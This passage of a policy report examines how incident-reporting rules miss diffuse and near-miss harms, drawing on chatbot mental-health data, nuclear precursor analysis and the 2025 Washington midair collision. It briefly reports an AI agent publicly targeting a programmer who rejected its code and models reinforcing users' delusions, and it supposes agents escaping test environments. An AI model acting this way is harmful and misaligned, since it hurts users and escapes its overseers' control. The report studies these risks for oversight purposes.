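| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

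The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents with an identifiable AI cause. Assessors could rate psychological harm "escalate" only because the fourth criterion let them group interactions that were each too minor to count.

Even that result is uncertain, because the severity scale has no way to add up harm across categories. The assessors had to judge the cluster severe as a whole, and another team might have judged differently. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this as a general problem with their approach. They chose the ten incidents themselves and had no independent list of correct answers, so the test is better for finding gaps in the criteria than for measuring how often the criteria give the right result.

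The paper blames four design patterns for harms that existing rules miss:

- Rules wait for confirmed harm even when the time to prevent a disaster is short. By contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox.
- Rules assess incidents one at a time, so many small harms with the same cause never count together.
- Legal definitions, such as the EU's fundamental-rights limb, can be impossible to apply to the data in a developer's logs.
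- Rules look for separate events when the harm is continuous.

Better triggers alone would not fix these problems, because a trigger needs an agreed definition of the harm and the data to apply it. Gomez and colleagues think this is why rules favour deaths and property damage, which people already know how to count.

### Standing conditions

Continuous harm is the pattern that best fits chatbots. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for an ongoing harm, usually mild for each person, that affects a large population and has no clear start or end. Something similar can happen to one person. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, some users drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, usually without a single tipping point.

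If a reporting trigger depends on whether harm is present, ongoing harm will meet it either all the time or never. Under the EU's rules, one case of serious psychological illness can be enough to require a report, so a company with hundreds of millions of users might always have one due if it could trace the illnesses to its product. Gradual distress across separate conversations will never meet California's single-incident threshold. Under either rule, the authorities can't tell whether the problem is getting worse.

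Suicides and hospital admissions are still separate events, and ordinary reporting can cover them when someone makes the connection to a chatbot.

### Reporting a change in the rate

Gomez and colleagues propose that companies measure the usual rate of a harm, called the baseline, and report abnormal changes. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way. The Bank of England also requires financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. For AI, the proposal has three steps: agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously, and set tolerances, which may limit spikes or sustained rises or impose a fixed ceiling.

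In an invented example, a company finds that over six months an average of 70 in every 100,000 weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, the same rate as OpenAI's 0.07%. The company would have to report if the rate went above 84 in any month (20% over the baseline), stayed above 77 for three months in a row (10% over), or went above 100.

| Month | Users per 100,000 | Report due? |
|---|---|---|
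| 7 | 71 | No |
| 8 | 78 | No, first month above 77 |
| 9 | 79 | No, second month above 77 |
| 10 | 81 | Yes, third month above 77 |
| 11 | 90 | Yes, above 84 |
| 12 | 83 | Yes, still above 77 |

A trigger based on the presence of harm would require a report every month or never. With a baseline, the first report comes in month 10, and investigators know to look for a change around month 8, such as a new model release.

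Some changes in the rate would be false alarms. If the company checked a random sample of only 100,000 users a month, chance alone would typically move the count by about 8 in either direction, and the count would exceed 84 roughly one month in twenty. A larger sample solves that problem, but changing the detection software could also change the rate. The company would have to run the old and new software side by side for a few months to see how much of a rise was real.

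The number of people affected can also grow while the rate stays the same. If the rate stays at 70 per 100,000 users while the service grows from 800 million to 900 million users, 70,000 more people show signs of illness each week, and no report is due.

With a baseline, existing harm also counts as normal, however bad it is. The problem gets worse if the company keeps updating the baseline. Suppose it uses the average of the previous six months, and the rate rises by 2% every month. The rate stays about 7% above the baseline, within both tolerances, even though it grows by 61% in two years. The rise would trigger only the fixed ceiling of 100, after about a year and a half.

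Tests by Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, show why even a ceiling should be lowered over time. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. The older models GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. A baseline from the time of GPT-4o would have allowed behaviour that developers were later able to reduce greatly. Because the simulated users stay the same across models, the tests also separate changes in the product from changes in who uses it. But they measure how models respond, which is only part of what determines how many people come to harm.

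### Who holds the data, and what they count

A regulator could not run this kind of monitoring alone, because the companies hold the conversations. Transluce used anonymised data on real users, but depended on agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Without a legal duty to share data, companies would choose their own baselines and could stop publishing figures when they became embarrassing. Gomez and colleagues think reliable baselines will probably require data from several developers.

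Those developers would first have to count the same thing. OpenAI's figure covers users with signs of illness, while Anthropic's covers conversations with the potential to distort beliefs, values or actions. McBain, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (2026) that definitions can greatly change the result. In their analysis of 620,699 ChatGPT conversations, summarised in epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), 0.21% concerned mental health if a real person had to be seeking help for a psychological problem. If any mental health content was enough, the share was 4.90%, about 23 times as high.

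McBain and colleagues suggest separate categories for crises, requests for clinical help, and everyday emotional conversation. These categories would suit baseline monitoring because a rise in crises is alarming, while a rise in people talking about a bad day may not be.

### Finding a pattern in individual reports

Users, relatives and doctors could also report harm directly. One report is weak evidence that a product is dangerous, but many reports together can reveal a pattern. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for finding groups that a system harms unusually often.

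The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of all users. If men under 30 are 10% of users but file 25% of reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5. Whoever runs the database chooses a worrying factor, such as 2, and checks after every new report whether the evidence shows that any group exceeds it.

Checking so often, and for so many groups, makes false alarms more likely, so the test requires stronger evidence when there are more groups. In the experiments, the probability of ever wrongly flagging a group was meant to stay below 10%.

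Dai and colleagues tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With a factor of 2 and 29 groups defined by age and sex, one version of the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected. The researchers knew which side effect to look for, but a regulator watching a new chatbot might not.

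Reporting bias enters because some groups report more readily than others:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative tendency to report

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The relative tendency to report is the group's number of reports per harmful event divided by the average number. Suppose a group is over-represented among reports by a factor of 1.75 and is at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a harmful event. Its risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

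No one can tell from the reports alone whether 1.25 is the right limit. In a simulation with real mortgage data, Dai and colleagues looked for groups whose financially healthy applicants were often refused loans. When applicants with weaker finances were the most likely to complain, one version of the test flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 5% above normal. More cautious versions avoided this but needed many more reports.

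For chatbots, too few reports may be a bigger problem than too many. Sharma and colleagues found that users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave better ratings than average, so they are unlikely to complain. If a chatbot harmed people prone to delusions three times as often as other users, but they were one-fifth as likely to report it, their factor would be 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the test would show them as under-represented. Reports from relatives and doctors could correct some of this.

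The method also finds only unequal harm, because no group would stand out if a chatbot harmed every group at the same rate and they all reported equally. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) suggests that a positive result might prompt further inquiry into harm to the group identified. Strong enough evidence would then trigger the inquiry, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

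### Lawsuits and companion-chatbot laws

Lawsuits can address harms that catastrophe laws leave out, because a court can hear a case about harm to one person. In February 2026, OpenAI said that a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Coordination saves time but does not combine the injuries into one larger harm. Each plaintiff still has to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular injury, and researchers have been unable to settle whether it causes such injuries among users in general. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court.

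California also has a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. As enacted, it requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring at-risk users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York similarly requires AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts.

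None of these duties depends on a minimum number of victims. From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These counts could become a crude baseline, although a rise might mean more distress, more users or better detection. These laws deal mainly with suicide and self-harm, so they would do much less to reveal a rise in delusions.

### The four test events under baseline monitoring

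Assume that a company tracks deaths, financial losses and unauthorised actions by its models every month, and must report abnormal increases.

- Event A (60 deaths at once) would appear as a spike, but an ordinary incident report would reach the authorities sooner.
- Event B (3 deaths in each of 40 cases) averages 10 deaths a month, which would stand out against a baseline near zero, unless the flaw already existed when the company set the baseline.
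- Event C (two million losses of $600) would appear as a rise in losses if enough customers complained, and the test by Dai and colleagues could detect it only if some groups lost money more often than others.
- Event D (the harmless escape that could have killed 10,000) would appear as one unauthorised action, with nothing in the count to distinguish it from a trivial one.

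## Nuclear power: Three Mile Island and counting near misses by probability

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated how close each serious failure at a reactor came to damaging the core, which a count of incidents can't show. It also applies an older severity threshold based on harm outside the plant. Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American nuclear power station, fell below that threshold.

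### The extraordinary nuclear occurrence

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open, and much of its core melted. The governor advised some people within five miles to leave.

The Price-Anderson Act provides money from private insurance, electric utilities and the government for claims after nuclear accidents. Claimants may still have to prove that the plant's owner was negligent, which can be very difficult. In 1966 Congress changed the rules for any accident that the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The NRC (1980) explained in its ruling on Three Mile Island that claimants then need not prove negligence, defendants can't argue that a claimant contributed to the injury, and claimants have more time to sue. Claimants must still prove that the accident caused them a loss and how large it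 was.

The NRC can declare an extraordinary nuclear occurrence only if both the release of radiation and the damage outside the plant are substantial. *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), gives the criteria.

| Test | What is enough to meet it |
|---|---|
| Release | A possible dose to one person off site of more than 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 rem to the thyroid or another organ, or 60 rem to the skin |
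| | Or contamination above set levels on 100 square metres of off-site property |
| Damage | Five people off site dead or in hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material |
| | Or $2.5 million of damage to one person, or $5 million in total |
| | Or $5,000 of damage to each of 50 people, and $1 million in total |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.

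The damage test aggregates the losses of different people, including the cost of evacuating. The release test has an incident boundary of sorts, since an event can consist of "one or more related happenings". The dollar amounts date from 1968, so inflation has made them much easier to reach.

### Why Three Mile Island fell short

The accident fell far short of meeting the release test. The highest dose anyone off site received was probably about 0.075 rem, less than 1/250 of the whole-body criterion. The NRC's staff calculated the dose for a hypothetical person who always moved to where the radiation was highest. Based on measurements, that person's whole-body dose would have been 1/14 of the criterion, though the skin dose would have come much closer to its own criterion.

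Lawyers for residents proposed a harsher case, a child who stayed downwind at the edge of the site through about six weeks of iodine releases. They argued that the child's thyroid dose would meet the criterion. The NRC rejected the scenario as unrealistic.

The NRC made no finding on damage. Congress and the regulators seem to have had in mind a sudden, large release, but most of the losses at Three Mile Island came from evacuation, anxiety and disrupted business. The $5 million damage criterion may well have been met, since claimants had received more than $70 million by 2000, mostly for evacuation costs, according to the NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000).

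The NRC also defined the incident in a way that worked against the residents. It decided that the accident had ended on 9 May 1979, when releases returned to normal levels, and that any high release during the clean-up would be a separate incident. The residents' lawyers asked the NRC to postpone a negative decision until such releases were no longer possible. It refused because Congress had wanted quick decisions and the clean-up could take years.

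After the ruling, claimants had to rely on ordinary state law, with no special help in proving negligence. They could still win compensation, as the $70 million shows. A ruling in their favour would have helped less with illness claims, where the hardest task is usually proving that radiation caused the illness.

The NRC conceded that the accident was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance" and that the criteria needed review. One commissioner thought the criteria reflected an outdated and overly relaxed view of acceptable doses.

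### Twenty-one years to leave the criteria alone

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned for looser criteria in July 1979 on behalf of five residents. In 1985 the NRC proposed three options, two of which would have cut the whole-body criterion from 20 rem to 5.

Under one of these two, a collective dose of 100,000 person-rem within 50 miles would also have counted as proof of substantial damage. Collective dose is the sum of everyone's doses, so a million people with 0.1 rem each would have been enough. This counts diffuse harm directly, but it would not have changed the result for Three Mile Island. The usual estimate is that about two million people received an average of 0.001 rem, or 2,000 person-rem in all.

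The third option would have dropped the separate damage test and inferred damage from high radiation levels.

In October 2000 the NRC withdrew all three. It argued that 5 rem would not normally make anyone ill, and that the law required separate findings on release and damage. Eight of the ten commenters who took a position on changing the criteria opposed it, representing about 21 organisations, many of them utilities. An official at one utility had warned that a lower threshold would raise insurance premiums. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) criticised both the delay and the outcome. The NRC explained that it had given the petition a low priority.

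The high threshold is easier to defend because it only determines how much claimants must prove in court. Under the regulations, it is separate from the NRC's safety limits, and its numbers don't mark the point where radiation becomes dangerous. If the NRC had also used this threshold to decide which accidents to investigate, it could have ignored Three Mile Island.

### The International Nuclear Event Scale

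The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 to explain events to the public. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials rate an event on three criteria and use the highest result.

| Criterion | What it covers | Highest possible level |
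|---|---|---|
| People and the environment | Doses to people and releases of radioactive material | 7 |
| Barriers and controls | Damage to the core and contamination inside the plant | 5 |
| Defence in depth | Loss of safety layers, even if nothing escapes | 3 |

Three Mile Island is at level 5 on the international scale for nuclear accidents because its core was severely damaged, although its off-site release alone would have put it much lower. Chernobyl and Fukushima are at level 7. Because the scale counts damage inside the plant, an accident can fall below an American liability threshold and still be among the worst on the scale.

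The third criterion covers near misses, which it ranks by the safety layers that remain, without estimating the probability of an accident. An event that leaves a reactor with no safety layers can reach level 3 but can't go higher unless it also does damage. The scale is useful for comparing single events but has no rule for adding them up.

### How the precursor programme works

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme does estimate that probability. It grew out of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first full calculation of the risk of accidents at commercial reactors. Three years later, a review group recommended applying the study's methods to real failures as they occurred. The NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island.

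Analysts begin with an event tree, a diagram of the ways an accident could develop. Each branch is a point where a safeguard works or fails. Suppose that a storm cuts off a reactor's outside power:

1. If backup generator A works, the reactor is safe. It fails 1 time in 20.
2. If A fails but generator B works, the reactor is also safe. B fails 1 time in 20 too.
3. If both fail, staff try to restore power before the core overheats. They fail 1 time in 10.

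Analysts calculate the probability of core damage by multiplying the probabilities of the failures on the path to it. If a safeguard failed in the real event, they set its probability of failure to 1.

| What happened | Calculation | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Power lost, both generators available | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.00025 |
| Power lost, one generator under repair | 1 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.005 |
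| Power lost, both generators failed | 1 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the second row, even if generator B worked on the day, analysts still use its usual failure rate of 1 in 20, so its success does not lower the calculated risk. The example assumes that the generators fail independently. Real models also include common causes, such as a flood or a bad repair, that could disable both.

Sometimes inspectors find a fault before anything has called on the broken equipment. Analysts then calculate the increase in risk over the period when the fault existed:

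increase = probability of core damage with the fault − probability without it

Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event is generally a precursor if the probability of core damage, or the increase in it, is at least one in a million. It is an important precursor at one in 10,000 and a significant one at one in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress every year, even if they hurt nobody. In the late 1990s, its goal was no more than one a year (NRC, 1999).

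Most event reports never need a full calculation. In 2024 the programme received 165 reports and quickly screened out 141 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Analysts studied the other 24 and found nine precursors, and a tenth precursor came from an inspection.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. While repairing one nozzle, they discovered by chance that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had corroded a cavity through the steel lid. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the steel was 6.63 inches thick, and only a thin stainless-steel liner still held back the high-pressure water. The liner was not designed to do this. Congress's audit agency called it the most serious safety issue at a US nuclear power plant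 since Three Mile Island (GAO 2004).

The plant's owner found two more faults that year. If the lid had burst, pumps would have had to collect the escaped water from a sump and recirculate it to cool the core. But loose paint and debris could have blocked the sump, and debris could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimates the combined effect of the three faults over one year. These four paths account for most of the risk:

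| Path to core damage | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Large break, sump blocks, operators can't recover | 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.0048 |
| Medium break, operators fail to cool the reactor quickly, pumps fail | 0.015 × 0.06 × 1 | 0.0009 |
| Medium break, sump blocks, operators can't recover | 0.015 × 0.03 × 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Small break, operators fail to cool the reactor, pumps fail | 0.17 × 0.001 × 1 | 0.0002 |

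They add up to about 0.006, or a 1 in 170 chance of core damage, which is six times the threshold for a significant precursor. The NRC's final figure is the same, though its full model has more paths and uses slightly different inputs. The chance was this high mainly because the hole in the lid raised the yearly chance of a large break from 5 in a million to 3 in 100.

The three faults were far worse together than separately. The NRC estimated the risk at about 600 in a million for the lid alone, 1 in a million for the sump and 3 in a million for the pumps, which add up to only a tenth of the combined risk. The damaged lid made a break much more likely, and the other two faults made one much harder to survive. An aggregation rule that added up separately assessed events would have missed this interaction. The programme tells analysts to look for faults that overlap in time, although they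 usually search other event reports no more than a year back.

The exact figure is uncertain because analysts relied partly on expert judgement about how fast the cavity had grown, and had only rough estimates of how often the sump would block. Under other plausible assumptions, the result ranged from about 0.002 to 0.03. That whole range is above the threshold of 0.001, so the classification is much more certain than the figure. The NRC took until January 2005, almost three years after the discovery, to finish the analysis.

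### Adding up the near misses

Analysts can combine precursors into an estimate for the whole industry:

core damage rate ≈ Σ pᵢ ÷ N

Here pᵢ is the probability of core damage for precursor i, and N is the number of reactor-years, meaning reactors multiplied by years of operation. This formula is a working version of the probability-weighted sum that counts core damage as the only harm.

Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years and have 72 near misses, called precursors. Two have a core-damage probability of 0.00065 each, and the other 70 average 0.00001. The sum is 0.0013 + 0.0007 = 0.002. Dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives 0.000002, or one damaged core every 500,000 reactor-years. The two worst events contribute 65% of the total. Similarly, Hunter reports 74 precursors in the real programme from 2015 to 2024, two of which accounted for about 65% of the risk. A simple count of near misses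 would have given each of those two the same weight as any other.

The programme's first estimate, for 1969 to 1979, was 0.0023 severe core damage accidents per reactor-year, or about one every 430 reactor-years (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). Analysts based it on 169 precursors they found by reviewing some 19,400 reports. For 1980 and 1981 the estimate was 0.00016, about 14 times lower. There were about as many precursors per year, but they were less dangerous. Sattison attributes the improvement to more reliable systems, extra protective features and weaker links between failures.

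### The record since 1979

The NRC's 2024 description lists every significant precursor, apart from Three Mile Island itself, which it excludes because the core was actually damaged. With Hunter's results for the rest of 2024, the numbers since the accident are:

| Period | Significant precursors |
|---|---|
| April to December 1979 | 5 |
| 1980s | 12 |
| 1990s | 3 |
| 2000s | 1 |
| 2010 to 2024 | 0 |

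The only one since 2000 is the 2002 discovery at Davis-Besse. The plant appears seven times on the full list, including for September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open there, as one did at Three Mile Island 18 months later.

The number of important precursors has varied more since 2010. The NRC found seven events at or above one in 10,000 from 2010 to 2012, and Hunter reports two from 2015 to 2024. The 74 precursors in that decade are the fewest in any ten years of the programme, but the yearly rate showed no clear trend within the decade. Precursors involving emergency diesel generators have increased recently, with 16 in three years, which equals the previous record.

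The long decline is probably real, but some of it may come from changes in the method. Sattison warns against inferring overall trends from the reports, because the NRC repeatedly changed its models and its criteria for selecting events. From the 1992 analyses onward, for example, analysts gave plants credit for additional backup equipment and procedures. This change may well have made the analyses more accurate, but it makes newer events look safer than similar older ones.

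American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1980 without another severe core damage accident. At the rate estimated for the 1970s, the expected number would be about ten, so the risk has almost certainly fallen since then. But at the rate estimated for 1980 and 1981, the expected number is only 0.7, and a record of zero would be quite likely. Accident statistics alone therefore can't show whether reactors have become safer since 1981. Precursors can provide some evidence if the models are sound.

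### What AI developers have and lack

The method needs a model of how accidents develop, known failure rates and reliable reports. AI developers have parts of each.

A model of accidents is harder to build for AI than for reactors because AI has many possible disasters. Core damage is a single, well-defined outcome, and reactors have a fixed set of safety systems. An AI agent could cause harm through a cyberattack, a weapon or sabotage of its developer's research. Chin's 2025 paper on catastrophic AI risks maps step-by-step paths from hazard to harm, which is a start. The first nuclear models were also crude, with one set of event trees for each of the two main reactor types and only four ways for an accident to begin. The programme did not adopt plant-specific models until its 1994 analyses.

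Failure rates are a bigger problem because an AI company may replace its model within months, whereas reactors of similar design run for decades and operators test their pumps regularly. Copies of one model can also fail in the same way at the same time, so multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent could greatly understate the risk. Unlike nuclear engineers, though, AI developers can run the same test thousands of times, so they could measure quite accurately how often agents escape from a test environment. It is much harder to estimate how often an escape would lead to mass deaths, because nobody can safely test that.

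The uncertainty can be very large. Suppose three safeguards stand between an escape and a disaster, and analysts can say only that each fails between 3% and 30% of the time. If they fail independently, the probability of disaster is between 0.000027 and 0.027. That range spans a factor of 1,000, compared with about 15 at Davis-Besse. The event could be far below the threshold for a significant precursor or far above it. Event D, the harmless escape with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, would have ten times the threshold probability, but only if analysts could justify that estimate.

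Governments could fix reporting soonest. Sattison considers the nuclear industry uniquely well placed to start a precursor programme, because the law already required plants to report failures of safety functions. NRC inspectors work permanently at each plant and penalties are severe, so compliance is "virtually absolute". AI companies keep detailed logs, but no government inspectors are stationed in their laboratories, and California's reporting rule covers most escapes only if someone is hurt. Without compulsory reports, a regulator's total could fall because companies disclosed fewer near misses.

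## Aviation: recorded near misses before the 2025 Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Aviation authorities record near misses on a scale that few industries match, and they had years of records of helicopters and airliners passing close to each other around the airport. These records did not prevent the collision, largely because of how people had defined, shared and reviewed them.

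### Accidents, serious incidents and incidents

Aviation authorities mostly sort near misses into classes, rather than weighting them by probability as nuclear regulators do. The classes come from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation.

An event is an accident if it kills or seriously injures someone, if it badly damages the aircraft, or if the aircraft disappears. The threshold for serious injury is low. The British government's *Definition of aircraft accident and serious incident* counts any broken bone except simple fractures of the fingers, toes or nose.

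In aviation, a serious incident is a near miss. BAAI's *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13* uses the older definition, that "an accident nearly occurred", with a note that the difference from an accident "lies only in the result". The current definition, in the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka's *Aircraft Accident and Incidents*, requires "a high probability of an accident". Any other event that affects or could affect safety is an incident.

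In aviation, a near collision that hurts nobody ranks above turbulence that bruises a passenger. The OECD's scale for AI does the reverse and places hazards below incidents. Classification also matters because countries must investigate accidents and any serious incidents involving aircraft over 2,250 kilograms.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a high probability. Hong Kong's Air Accident Investigation Authority (AAIA) considers whether the event could credibly have become an accident and how effective the remaining defences were. This is a sensible test for a single event, but it can't identify a place where hundreds of lesser events have happened.

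### Investigation without blame

Under Annex 13, naming the causes of an accident does not imply that anyone was at fault or legally liable. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, cannot punish anyone. US law also bars its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, as the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) explains.

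Pilots and controllers who expect investigators to help punish them have good reason to say as little as possible. Other authorities can still prosecute or fine people, and victims can still sue, but both have to build their own cases.

### NASA's reporting system

The United States also collects reports of events too minor for an investigation. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed. *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), traces the reporting system to the lack of information sharing that this crash revealed.

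The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, started a safety reporting programme in 1975. NASA took over handling the reports the next year, so that pilots would not have to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA (2021) invites reports from pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else who notices an actual or potential safety problem.

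NASA's experts screen each report and alert the authorities to urgent hazards. They then combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details, code the result and add it to a public database.

In return, people who report get limited protection. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, which extends the system to drone operators, treats a report as evidence of a "constructive attitude". Even if the FAA finds that the person broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence, subject to conditions that NASA lists:

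- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person guilty of another violation in the past five years.
- The person filed the report within 10 days.

The finding that the person broke a rule still stands. AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to get this protection. A pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude has much more reason to file one than a pilot who followed every rule on a badly designed route, so NASA's reports are good for discovering hazards but poor for estimating how common they are.

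### The collision

The helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on a published path called Route 4, which had a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The airliner had been heading for the main runway when a controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33, whose approach crosses the river.

The controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner. They replied that they could see it and asked for "visual separation", which makes the pilots responsible for keeping clear by eye. The controller agreed. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller checked again and told them to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key and blocked most of the instruction.

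The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, so the helicopter was above its 200-foot limit. Yet even at 200 feet over the east bank, it would have passed only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach. Several Army pilots told investigators they had assumed the limit kept them safely apart from landing aircraft.

In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB's list of causes begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. The list also includes the FAA's failure to review the route and the available data, and overreliance on visual separation.

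### What the records contained

After the crash, analysts searched radar data on 944,179 commercial flights to and from the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), gives three counts of close approaches between airliners and helicopters.

| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Events | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
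| Less than 1 nautical mile (about 6,076 feet) | Less than 400 feet | 15,214 | 390 |
| Less than 600 feet | Less than 400 feet | 210 | 5.4 |
| Less than 1,500 feet | Less than 200 feet | 85 | 2.2 |

The figures of 15,214 and 85 are unchanged from the preliminary findings. The 15,214 events include both the 210 and the 85, which may overlap.

The 15,214 events cannot all be called near disasters, because the radar data do not show whether the pilots could see each other and had agreed to keep clear, and two aircraft most of a mile apart may be in no danger. The 85 are more alarming, and every one involved an arriving airliner.

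People had also reported close calls between helicopters and other aircraft near the airport.

| Source | Reports | Period | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, voluntary | 85 | 2020 to 2024 | Airlines and a data-sharing programme |
| Controllers, voluntary | 26 | 2011 to 2023 | FAA and the data-sharing programme |
| Controllers, compulsory | 90 | 2013 to 2024 | FAA and the data-sharing programme |
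| NASA's system | 33 | 1988 to 2024 | Everyone |
| Army near-miss system | 0 | 2019 to 2025 | Army |

The numbers of pilot reports and radar events are both 85 by coincidence. The rows can't be added together, because several people may have reported the same event. NASA received only about one relevant report a year, while radar recorded more than two very close approaches a month.

### Why no one acted

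No organisation had all the information about the near misses. The airline could not see the FAA's radar data. The Army did not take part in the data-sharing programme and did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off a collision alarm in an airliner, and one operator changed its procedures after it found out.

The FAA had access to most of the data but no standard definition of "too close". An automated tool flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed these one at a time and classified none as a near midair collision. NTSB chair Homendy (2026) explains in the testimony *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the reviews were subjective and mostly concerned compliance with rules. A close pass under visual separation could comply with the rules and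 still be dangerous.

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. It does not give these instructions to aircraft descending below 900 feet, so a count of them leaves out the part of the approach where the Washington collision happened. Comparing airports by that count, an obvious check, would have been reassuring. The system gave 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights near Washington, below the national average of 21.7, which ranked the airport 114th of 257.

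Grouping the events by location made the problem much easier to see. A map of close encounters made after the crash showed clusters at the collision site and to the north and south of the airport. The map made it clear that the route itself was a problem, which was easy to miss in a list of individual reports because each encounter could look like one crew's mistake.

The Air Current reports that on 24 May 2013, a regional jet aborted its landing and narrowly missed a military helicopter in the same place. Controllers at the airport set up a working group that year and proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach. Members recalled little or no response, and the NTSB found no documents recording the proposal or a reply.

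The group later used the automated reports to identify three "hotspots", one at the site of the 2025 collision, and asked the FAA to mark them on the helicopter chart. The FAA accepted other changes from the group but rejected the hotspots because the term applied to ground movements and the chart's specifications did not include them.

Adding up near misses by place was therefore necessary but not enough, because no rule required anyone with authority over the route to respond to the danger the controllers had found. An aggregation rule could have required a response, such as a published review whenever very close approaches at one location exceeded a set number in a year.

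Fear may also have kept some events out of the records. A safety specialist who had worked at the tower said that managers discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns. But controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable using the voluntary system. Confidential reporting can protect people from action by the regulator, but gives them little protection from a manager who already knows who complained.

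### The recommendations

The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. It asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of these encounters and their locations, and notify everyone involved in a near collision while the data were still available. It asked the Army to monitor flight data from its helicopters and find out what stops its pilots from reporting.

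The FAA restricted helicopter flights immediately after the crash and removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. The radar counts strengthened the case for a permanent change, but the FAA imposed the first restrictions only after 67 people had died.

Progress since then has been uneven. By September 2026, the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*). Skores (2026, *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter*) reported that aircraft were still getting too close together. In November the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of the airport's capacity (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

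### Do near misses predict disasters?

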